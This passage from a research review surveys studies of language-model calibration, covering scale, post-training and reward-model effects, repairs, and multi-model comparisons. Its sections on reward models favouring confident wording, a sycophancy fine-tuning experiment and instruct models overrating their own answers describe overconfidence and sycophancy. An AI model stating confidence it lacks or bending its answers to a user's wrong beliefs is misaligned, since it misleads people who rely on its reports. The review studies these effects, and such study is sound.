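In these experiments, Brier scores understate the improvement with size on arithmetic, programming and word problems. The smallest models got almost everything wrong on these tasks, so they could earn a good Brier score by giving every answer a P(True) near 0. AUROC avoids this problem. Solved examples in the prompt improved the calibration of P(True) much more than its AUROC.

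The team also tested the entropy of 200 sampled answers to each question as a signal of correctness, on the hypothesis that a model's answers vary less when they are likely to be right. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, the AUROC of this signal fell as models grew, because larger models often wrote many different programs that all worked. The entropy calculation treated each different program as a separate answer, so the fall reflects a weakness of the signal and does not show that larger models were worse at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones.

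### Predicting success before answering

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. They added an extra output to the network and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the probability that a sampled answer would be right, which they called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". The training target for each question was the fraction of 30 sampled answers that were right.

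The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model, first trained on TriviaQA alone and then on the first four tasks listed. Neither version was trained on GSM8K's word problems. AUROC measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from the others.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier, trivia training | Brier, four-task training |
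|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Larger models were better calibrated on trivia, and their predictions generalized better to tasks they weren't trained on. But the ranking of questions generalized much better than the probabilities. After training on trivia alone, the predictor had an excellent AUROC on arithmetic, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training that included arithmetic. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to nearly every item.

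P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

A good P(IK) score could still reflect how hard a question is for any model, rather than what this particular model knows. To separate the two, the team compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. On trivia questions that only model A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model was more confident than the other on the questions only it answered correctly, but by just five to seven percentage points, so much of the signal probably reflects general difficulty.

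### Pythia by size and training step

Zhu and colleagues tested the Pythia models on three tasks. The first was to predict the next token in ordinary text, as in pretraining. The second was to predict the first token of the name of a person, place or other entity in a Wikipedia passage, which tests factual knowledge. The third was MMLU, with five solved examples in the prompt.

On ordinary text, ECE was below 0.1 for every model, and size made little difference. The theory would predict this, since pretraining optimises exactly these probabilities. On the factual task, accuracy and calibration improved more clearly with size.

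The MMLU result is more revealing because ECE fell steadily with size while accuracy stayed close to chance for all the models, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement. The larger models had lower confidence, closer to their actual accuracy. This improves only calibration, and even a model that guesses at random can do it by lowering its confidence.

More training had similar effects to more parameters. Zhu and colleagues measured the calibration of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at checkpoints from step 256 to the final step, 143,000. On ordinary text, ECE settled at a low level early, while accuracy kept rising. On MMLU, ECE fell during training even though accuracy hardly changed, then rose at the last step, possibly because of overfitting. Calibration also improved steadily with size in Llama 2, OPT and FLAN-T5, but less regularly in the first LLaMA models, so Zhu and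 colleagues caution that factors other than size may affect the trend.

### Accuracy and calibration error rising together

*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also uses the first LLaMA models. In in-context learning, a model learns a task from solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. The researchers varied the number of examples from zero to eight and measured the probability of the answer token.

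With few examples, accuracy and calibration error often rose together. On SST-2, a film-review sentiment task, one example raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 61% to 93% and its ECE from 0.083 to 0.163. With eight examples, accuracy reached 96% and ECE fell back to 0.080. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, ECE was still higher with eight examples (0.191) than with none (0.036), while accuracy rose from 39% to 66%. On a news-classification task, however, a single example greatly improved both measures.

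The comparison of sizes, with four examples in the prompt, also runs against the Anthropic result:

| Test | Measure | 7 billion | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| CommonsenseQA | ECE | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| OpenBookQA | Accuracy | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| OpenBookQA | ECE | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

These two tests don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that larger models ease the trade-off between accuracy and calibration. The researchers also report that a larger proportion of wrong answers had high confidence as models grew and prompts contained more examples. This is the clearest sign in the early studies of base models that low confidence may identify a shrinking share of errors.

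The prompts probably explain part of the disagreement with Kadavath and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, the solved examples in the prompt included explanations, so the model wrote an explanation before its answer. The measured confidence is therefore the probability of the answer given that explanation. If the explanation argues for a wrong option, the model can assign that option a probability close to 1. This doesn't account for the problem on SST-2, where the examples had no explanations, but that problem went away with more examples.

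### Base models from 2025 and 2026

Those experiments all used models from 2023 or earlier. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated the simplest measurement, next-token calibration, on Pythia and on newer base models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Their test text came from an August 2026 web crawl, so the models are less likely to have seen it in training.

Every model, from 14 million to 72 billion parameters, was well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. In Qwen2.5, ECE fell by 0.76 points between the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and the largest (72 billion). Almost all of the improvement came by 14 billion parameters. The change of 0.07 points from 14 to 72 billion was well within the margin of error, as was a fall of 0.25 points in Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion.

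They also tested whether pretraining leaves any easy way to reduce the loss through better calibration. For each model they fitted a two-parameter correction to the probability of its top token, then measured how much the correction reduced the loss on other text. In Qwen2.5 the reduction shrank with size, from 0.022% to 0.001%. In Pythia it mostly grew, from 0.0004% at 160 million parameters to 0.044% at 12 billion, the largest reduction for any model. These reductions are tiny, but they change with size in opposite directions, so the effect of size depends on the model family even for the quantity that pretraining optimises.

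Good next-token calibration does not show how much a model has failed to learn. To study that, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. If $\bar L$ is the copies' average loss, $L_{\text{pool}}$ the loss of their combined prediction and $E$ the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, then

$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}) + (L_{\text{pool}} - E)$$

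The left side is the avoidable loss. The first term on the right is the disagreement between copies, and the second is the avoidable loss that remains when their predictions are combined. In Delphi, a recent family of research models, disagreement accounted for about 9% of the avoidable loss at 447 million parameters and 14% at 9.7 billion. Comparing copies therefore reveals a larger share of the avoidable loss as the models grow, but most of it stays hidden even at the largest size. These percentages depend on an estimate of $E$, and the larger Delphi models had more training text as well as more parameters.

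There is less recent evidence on error discrimination for whole answers. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained probes, which are linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether the next token from a base Llama model would be correct. They tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, training separate probes for each of 16 sets of questions and keeping the best layer for each set. Averaged over the sets, the probes were right 67% of the time for the 1-billion-parameter model, 68% for the 3-billion and 69% for the 8-billion, where chance is 50%.

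The eightfold increase in size brought almost no improvement, but the models differ in more than size, since the 8-billion-parameter model comes from an earlier Llama release than the other two. A probe trained on one set of questions was often close to chance on another. P(IK) carried over better and improved with size, but Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model and tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas Cohen and colleagues left the models unchanged.

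### Free text and the largest models

The best evidence that size improves calibration comes from multiple choice, where the model sees the possible answers and replies with one letter. The improvement does not necessarily extend to free text. Nakkiran and colleagues found no trend of better calibration with size when base models wrote their own answers and confidence was measured by how much those answers agreed in meaning. For longer texts, Cao and colleagues found that models of different sizes needed about the same reduction in temperature to match their entropy to their log loss.

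ECE can fall with size even when the model's confidence changes very little. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), stated confidence stayed high at every size, and ECE fell because accuracy rose closer to it.

Few developers release base models at several sizes, so size comparisons repeatedly use Pythia, Llama and Qwen. The largest model in these comparisons has 72 billion parameters. There appears to be no public comparison of this kind for the strongest current systems, because their developers release only post-trained versions.

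## Comparing the same model before and after post-training

Most people use only post-trained models, so the good calibration of base models helps them only if it survives post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early evidence that it may not. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU before and after post-training, which included RLHF, and drew reliability diagrams from the token probabilities of all four answer letters, not just the one the model chose. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often the answers were correct, but the match was much worse after post-training.

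Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain the change. On the multiple-choice parts of the professional and academic exams in the same report, the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average. But OpenAI did not report error discrimination, so it is unclear whether the post-trained model also became worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. OpenAI also withheld the model's size and training method, so outsiders could not tell which part of post-training worsened calibration.

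### Six models with public weights

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made the same kind of comparison on newer models. They tested the base and instruct versions of a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on MMLU, using token probabilities. Post-training improved accuracy but worsened calibration in all six models.

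The last column of the table shows the instruct model's ECE divided by its error rate. A model that was certain of every answer would have a ratio of 1.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruct | Error rate, instruct | ECE divided by error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.309 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.207 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.270 | 0.89 |
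| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.168 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.419 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.96 |

Post-training raised ECE much less in the larger model of each family, but dividing by the error rate removes most of this difference because the larger models also made fewer errors. The model family, and presumably its training recipe, mattered more than size.

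Some of the damage to calibration could come from the chat format, which separates the user's messages from the model's. To test this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also gave the instruct models the base models' plain prompt. Average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the instruct models with the plain prompt, and 0.220 for the instruct models in chat format. Post-training therefore accounts for most of the increase.

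Other confidence signals were worse calibrated after post-training too. Average ECE rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 in the instruct models in chat format for P(True), and from 0.39 to 0.61 for stated percentages.

Tian and colleagues found that the stated probabilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4 were better calibrated than their token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. This seems to conflict with the figures for stated confidence from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, but Tian and colleagues asked each model about its own guess, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had each model rate all four options in turn, three of which are always wrong. A model that rates any answer highly will do far worse when it has to rate every option. Tian and colleagues also compared two measures of confidence within the same post-trained model, so their result does not show that post-training leaves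 the calibration of stated confidence unharmed.

### How far one temperature can repair the damage

According to the theory, moderate reward training can exaggerate a model's confidence while still leaving its answers in the right order. Simple rescaling should then correct much of the miscalibration. Kadavath and colleagues tried this in a quick experiment on a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, using the same base models as in their size comparison. The model was badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests.

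With two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86 and a confidence of 0.90 to 0.71. The order of the confidences stays the same, so error discrimination does not change. Since one temperature worked for several tests, RLHF probably sharpened the base model's probabilities fairly uniformly. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot correct.

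### Reward models that prefer confident wording

RLHF scores responses with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. If reward models give higher scores to confident wording, RLHF will train a model to state high confidence whether or not it is right. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested for this bias in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs a better response with a worse one, and added a random confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy of a response above an otherwise identical low-confidence copy, for both the better and the worse responses.

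The effect on the trained models is less clear. Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence in fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B before and after reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. They used six datasets, each with and without a chain of thought. They report that PPO worsened calibration, but ECE fell in 9 of their 12 comparisons for Llama. For Mistral, it rose in most comparisons, but always by less than 0.02.

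Higher accuracy can explain the falls in ECE. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On GSM8K with a chain of thought, Llama's average stated confidence would then have been about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after it. Accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, so ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 even though confidence rose slightly. Llama's AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.68 throughout, so its stated confidence was a poor guide to its errors even before PPO.

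These PPO runs did not include requests for the models to state their confidence, so the reward model's bias had little opportunity to affect training. In another run, Leng and colleagues added such requests to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the ordinary reward model. When this version of Llama answered without a chain of thought, its ECE was higher than before reinforcement learning on five of the six datasets. Its average AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51, which is close to chance. This is better evidence that the bias harms both calibration and discrimination, although discrimination was already poor before reinforcement learning.

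### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers uses no reward model, so it avoids this bias. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared it with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 examples of either answering commonsense questions or labeling prompts as safe or unsafe for content moderation. Reinforcement learning gave one point for a correct final answer and had no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

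The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results in percent. The models trained on CommonsenseQA were also tested on OpenBookQA, and those trained on OpenAI's moderation data on XSTest, to see whether the effects carried over to new data.

| Test | Accuracy, start | ECE, start | Accuracy, supervised | ECE, supervised | Accuracy, reinforcement | ECE, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
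| CommonsenseQA | 80.5 | 16.8 | 81.3 | 6.0 | 83.8 | 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6 | 7.2 | 91.8 | 4.3 | 94.4 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 81.8 | 17.3 | 88.1 | 3.9 | 88.8 | 10.7 |
| XSTest | 83.6 | 15.5 | 86.8 | 6.8 | 86.2 | 13.5 |

Reinforcement learning did not raise ECE here. The models remained mostly as overconfident as before, and Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the modest improvements largely to higher accuracy. The starting models already gave most answers a confidence near 100%. They had probably been through post-training, since they wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the experiment shows the effect of further training on models that were already overconfident.

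Supervised fine-tuning reduced ECE on all four tests, as the theory predicts for training with cross-entropy. But the objective was not the only difference between the two methods, since the supervised models learned to answer immediately while the reinforcement-trained models reasoned first.

Two further experiments suggest that the reasoning causes much of the overconfidence. Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 samples per question from the starting models and found that, in 95% to almost 100% of samples, the models gave the final answer a probability above 0.99. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that supported a different answer, the model switched to that answer in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The probability of the final token therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, and is a poor guide to whether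 the reasoning is sound.

Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had no well-calibrated samples to reinforce. The reward would not have favoured such samples anyway, because it depended only on whether the answer was right. Calibration also showed no consistent trend across the three model sizes. The study did not measure error discrimination, and tiny differences between confidences near 1 could in principle still rank right answers above wrong ones.

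### Planted answers and the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that RLHF can also harm calibration by making models sycophantic, so that their confidence follows the user's beliefs instead of the evidence. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested an extreme case by rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in its prompts. The reward was 1 for agreement, -1 for contradiction, and 0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident wording.

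Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after 750 steps, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Accuracy barely changed, and Sahoo did not measure discrimination. The model may not have learned much sycophancy. Before training, it corrected the planted answer in two of the three prompts checked, and a penalty for moving away from the starting model limited how much it could change. The calibration test also used the probabilities of the answer letters, so it could have missed a change that affected only the model's wording.

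There is clearer evidence that instruct models are overconfident in their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the six models a question and a possible answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. The same answer appeared either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's. Average confidence was higher when it appeared in the model's message, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal labels such as "high".

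The effect varied widely between models. With stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen. Average ECE was higher for the model's "own" answers with all three signals, but the comparison does not show whether discrimination is also worse.

### Ranking questions and ranking attempts

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, measured discrimination directly. They started from one instruct model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained three versions of it on the same mix of mathematics problems:

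- The supervised version imitated correct solutions written by a larger model.
- The reinforcement-trained version earned rewards for correct final answers.
- The distilled version wrote its own solutions, and the larger model's token probabilities served as the target at each step. This method is called on-policy distillation.

Li and colleagues measured each model's confidence by how strongly it concentrated its probability on a few possible next tokens. They tested whether confidence measured before any reasoning predicted which problems the model would solve, counting a problem as solved if the most common answer among many sampled solutions was right. After the reasoning, they took a vote among only the 10% of attempts at each problem with the highest average confidence. The table shows averages over four sets of mathematics problems.

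| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all attempts | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning had opposite effects before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, the reinforcement-trained model was usually more confident on the problems it went on to fail. Reversing its ranking would raise the AUROC to 0.68, so its confidence is still informative, but treating high confidence as a sign of success would be misleading. After reasoning, its confidence was the only one of the four that clearly improved the vote.

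The two results concern different kinds of ranking. Someone deciding which questions to send to an expert needs confidence to be comparable across questions, but the vote only uses it to separate good and bad attempts at the same question. A model could become better at picking out its best attempt and worse at recognising the problems it cannot solve. The AUROC figures are also less certain than they look, because the signal before reasoning comes from a single next-token distribution and two of the four test sets, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only 30 problems each.

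Li and colleagues also tracked confidence during the reasoning. In the reinforcement-trained model, correct and incorrect attempts had almost the same confidence at first and separated once the model had committed to an approach. In the supervised model, correct attempts had higher confidence for most of the reasoning, which made confidence useful for abandoning bad attempts early. On AIME 2024, stopping the least confident attempts until only 30% of the tokens remained raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%. The reinforcement-trained model gained less. Its accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.1% when half the tokens remained, but fell back to 22.9% at 30%.

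As its attempts progressed, the distilled model became more confident in wrong ones than in right ones, which explains why filtering by confidence made its vote less accurate. Averaging confidence over a whole attempt mixes the useful parts with the misleading ones. When Li and colleagues measured confidence over only the last 40% of each attempt by the reinforcement-trained model, a vote among the most confident 5% of attempts reached 63.5% accuracy. For the distilled model, they used only the first 60%, which raised the accuracy of a vote among the most confident 10% from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the 58.5% from counting every attempt.

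These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model and one subject, but they show that post-training can change both how useful the confidence signal is overall and where in a response it is useful.

### Repairs that leave the model alone

Much of the damage to calibration is reversible, and the easiest fix changes only the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking the model for its confidence. This lowered average ECE by 0.10 with P(True), 0.18 with stated percentages and 0.26 with verbal labels. These gains may overstate the practical benefit, because three-quarters of the answers in the test were wrong and almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. In ordinary use, the model would be rating its preferred answer, which is right much more often.

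Developers who have some labelled questions can instead rescale the probabilities. Sahoo used 200 MMLU questions to fit a correction called matrix scaling, which adjusts each option's probability using the probabilities of all the options. On the remaining 800 questions, ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042 for the model trained to be sycophantic and from 0.101 to 0.060 for the original model. A control model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning had an ECE of 0.037 after the correction. Sahoo interprets the difference between 0.042 and 0.037 as lasting damage from the sycophantic reward, but the original model never received that reward and had a higher ECE after correction than the other two models.

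Correcting a post-trained model's confidence may not require labels if the base model is available. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a 2025 method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment, that uses the well-calibrated base model to guide the correction. The method can only work where the base model's own confidence is reliable.

### Repairs that change the training

Leng and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the bias in reward models. The first continues the reward model's training on responses with random confidence scores. It teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on responses that people preferred and low confidence on those they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during reinforcement learning. If $\hat r$ is the score for the response with its confidence statement removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores and $s$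 is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the adjusted reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If the model states 90% confidence, a response that scores one point above the average gains 0.8, and one that scores one point below loses 0.8. Neither method needs to know which answers are correct, because both use the reward model's quality score as a proxy for correctness.

On CommonsenseQA without a chain of thought, Llama had an ECE of 0.173 after ordinary PPO. Correcting the reward model reduced this to 0.121, and adjusting the reward reduced it to 0.046. Both changes also raised accuracy slightly, but neither made the model's confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.582 with ordinary PPO, 0.557 with the corrected reward model and 0.584 with the adjusted reward.

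The adjusted reward also has a weakness because it is linear in $s$. The best policy is therefore to state 100% when the expected score is above average and 0% when it is below. The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* avoids this problem with a Brier-score penalty, but it requires checked answers and a model that states its confidence every time. Yaldiz and colleagues consider generating these statements too costly for many high-volume uses.

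They therefore changed how reinforcement learning treats the final answer token. The reward for correct answers trains the reasoning as before, while a separate cross-entropy loss trains the probability of the answer. The target is 100% when the answer is right and an equal probability for every option when it is wrong. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this lowered ECE relative to ordinary reinforcement learning on all four tests, from 14.8 to 10.6 points on CommonsenseQA, 4.9 to 1.8 on OpenBookQA, 10.7 to 7.1 on the moderation data and 13.5 to 6.4 on XSTest. Accuracy changed by less than three points on each.

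Some overconfidence is built into these targets. If an answer with $K$ options has a chance $p$ of being right, the loss is lowest when the model's confidence is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

With two options and a 70% chance of being right, the best confidence is therefore 85%. This version of the model was 88.5% accurate on the moderation data, so the effect alone would make it overconfident by about six points, close to the measured ECE of 7.1. Supervised fine-tuning has no such built-in error, and its ECE on the same data was 3.9.

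### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

The repairs above mainly adjust confidence values. A more ambitious approach is to train the model to recognise what it knows, as Kadavath and colleagues did with P(IK). *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) studied what models learn from such training. It used ten small open models, including both base and instruct versions, and three kinds of multiple-choice questions: academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Each model had to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it, without chain of thought.

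Accuracy here means the probability a model assigned to a question's correct option. The models were trained, each with a small added output, to predict this number. The test questions came from topics absent from the training set, such as ophthalmology in the medical data. Before training, the confidence the models stated as a written percentage had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04, where 1 is perfect). After training, the correlation between the added output and accuracy was 0.73. Part of the increase may come from replacing the written percentage with a trained output, but that output could not be usefully read before training.

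A correlation of 0.73 could arise in two ways. The model might have learned to tell when it is right, or it might have learned to tell when it would give the same answer every time. To separate these, Yax and colleagues also calculated each answer's consistency. If $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over $M$ options, consistency is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. If a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01. Repeated sampling would also show high consistency and low accuracy, because nearly every sample would be the same wrong answer.

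On the medical and academic questions, the learned confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical test, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model's confidence was high on questions it reliably got right, but also on many it reliably got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, even though it often scored far below that by repeatedly choosing the same wrong option.

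On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the arithmetic test was much closer to the training data. The models trained on addition, subtraction and harder multiplication, and the test contained easier multiplication. When models trained on arithmetic moved to medical or academic questions, their confidence again followed consistency more than accuracy. The further a question was from the training data, the more the learned confidence resembled consistency.

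The order in which the models learned the two signals supports this account. On the medical and academic data, they first learned to track consistency, and this skill carried over to new topics. With more training, they learned to predict accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but this did not carry over. Yax and colleagues compare the later stage to an outside observer who has watched the model answer similar questions and remembers which ones it tends to get wrong.

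Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the added output attached halfway through the network. This tests whether the output had simply been reading consistency from the end of the network, where the answer probabilities are about to appear. The correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but on medical and academic questions the learned confidence still followed consistency more closely than accuracy. On arithmetic, where it had followed accuracy more closely, most of that difference disappeared.

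Consistency is still useful, and probably becomes more so as models improve, because a more competent model is more often right when its answers are consistent, as Yax and colleagues point out. On unfamiliar questions, though, a false belief held as firmly as a true one can produce the same internal signal. A model trained to report that signal may then reveal the errors it is hesitant about but give high confidence to the ones it holds firmly. The experiments covered only small models answering multiple-choice questions directly, so they don't show whether larger models, or models that reason before judging themselves, can learn a signal that distinguishes firmly held false beliefs from true ones.

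## Surveys of many models, and comparisons at equal accuracy

Researchers test many models on the same questions to see whether more capable models usually have better confidence signals than less capable ones from other developers. Before-and-after experiments can't show this because they isolate the effect of one kind of training on one model. The surveyed models differ in size, age and training recipe all at once, so a correlation across them can show that capability and self-knowledge rise together, but not why.

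### Fourteen chat models

Plaut and colleagues provided the first broad evidence that calibration and error discrimination can diverge, using tests of chat models. Each model answered up to 6,000 questions from each of five sets: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text) and WinoGrande (working out whom a sentence refers to). They used two wordings of the prompt and collected nearly 600,000 answers in total. They measured confidence by the token probability of the chosen letter.

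Most of the models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.21, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
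| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Llama 3 8B matches the much larger Llama 2 70B in both accuracy and AUROC. Across the 12 models of known size, the correlation between AUROC and parameter count was only 0.58. Plaut and colleagues suggest that extra parameters improve discrimination mainly by making the model more capable.

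The correlation between AUROC and accuracy depends heavily on the weakest and strongest models. AUROC does not rise with accuracy among the seven of the 14 models that had accuracies between 56% and 70%. The three least accurate of these average 0.68, and the other four average 0.66. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, yet their AUROCs differ by 0.16. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which of two middling models has the higher AUROC.

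Plaut and colleagues expected discrimination, but not calibration, to keep improving as chat models became more capable. Their abstention test shows that better discrimination can still be less useful in practice. The test deducted two points for each wrong answer and let models abstain when their confidence was low. Abstaining raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 out of 100. GPT-4 Turbo had a better AUROC but gained only about five points, from 60.0 to 65.2, because it made far fewer errors without abstaining.

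### Larger and newer surveys

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models with 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and asked for a brief chain of thought with each answer. They compared three confidence signals: the average token probability over the whole response, a confidence number stated by the model, and how much doubt the model's wording conveyed (through words such as "probably"), as judged by another model, Llama 4 Maverick.

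When confidence was measured by token probabilities or stated numbers, larger models generally had lower ECE and higher AUROC. In the Qwen3 family, the versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were often close to guessing, while those with 14 and 32 billion did best. The gains were smaller among the largest models, and the 8-billion version was already competitive.

The AUROC of the wording signal partly showed the opposite trend, with small models doing better. This seems to be an artefact of small models often ignoring the instructions. The judge scored such responses as uncertain, and many of those responses were also wrong, which raised the small models' AUROC.

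Tao and colleagues found many exceptions to the link with accuracy. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B were among the most accurate models, but their token probabilities had high ECE and low AUROC. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was about 15 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4.1, yet it was among the best on all three signals. For the wording signal, a model's rank on calibration (ECE) was almost unrelated to its rank on discrimination (AUROC).

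Tao and colleagues found that post-training improved both ECE and AUROC in Qwen3. This appears to contradict the before-and-after comparisons, in which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training made Qwen3's answer-letter probabilities much worse calibrated. But the two studies measured different signals. One of Tao and colleagues' three signals is an average over the whole response, which mixes confidence in the answer with how predictable the wording is. The other two require a strict response format, which base models probably struggle with. Tao and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that post-training improves self-knowledge.

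*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models in March and April 2026. Each answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, without being asked for reasoning. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which was right 39% of the time, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was right 95% of the time. Cacioli does not report the correlation between accuracy and AUROC, but calculated from the published figures it is about 0.81, almost the same as in the 2024 survey. Among the 28 models with accuracy above 80%, it is still about 0.7.

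These figures come from a corrected version of the survey. The first version gave GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, an AUROC of 0.53. The analysis software had recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find a number in the response, which happened in 980 of 1,500 cases. On the 518 usable responses, the model's AUROC is 0.80.

As in the earlier survey, models with similar accuracy can differ widely in AUROC. Thirteen models were right between 93% and 95% of the time, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.81. OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B was right 88% of the time with an AUROC of 0.79, while its GPT-5.4 was right 90% of the time with an AUROC of 0.65. GPT-5.4 was about eight percentage points more accurate than its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini, but its AUROC was no higher.

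### Tests based on choices

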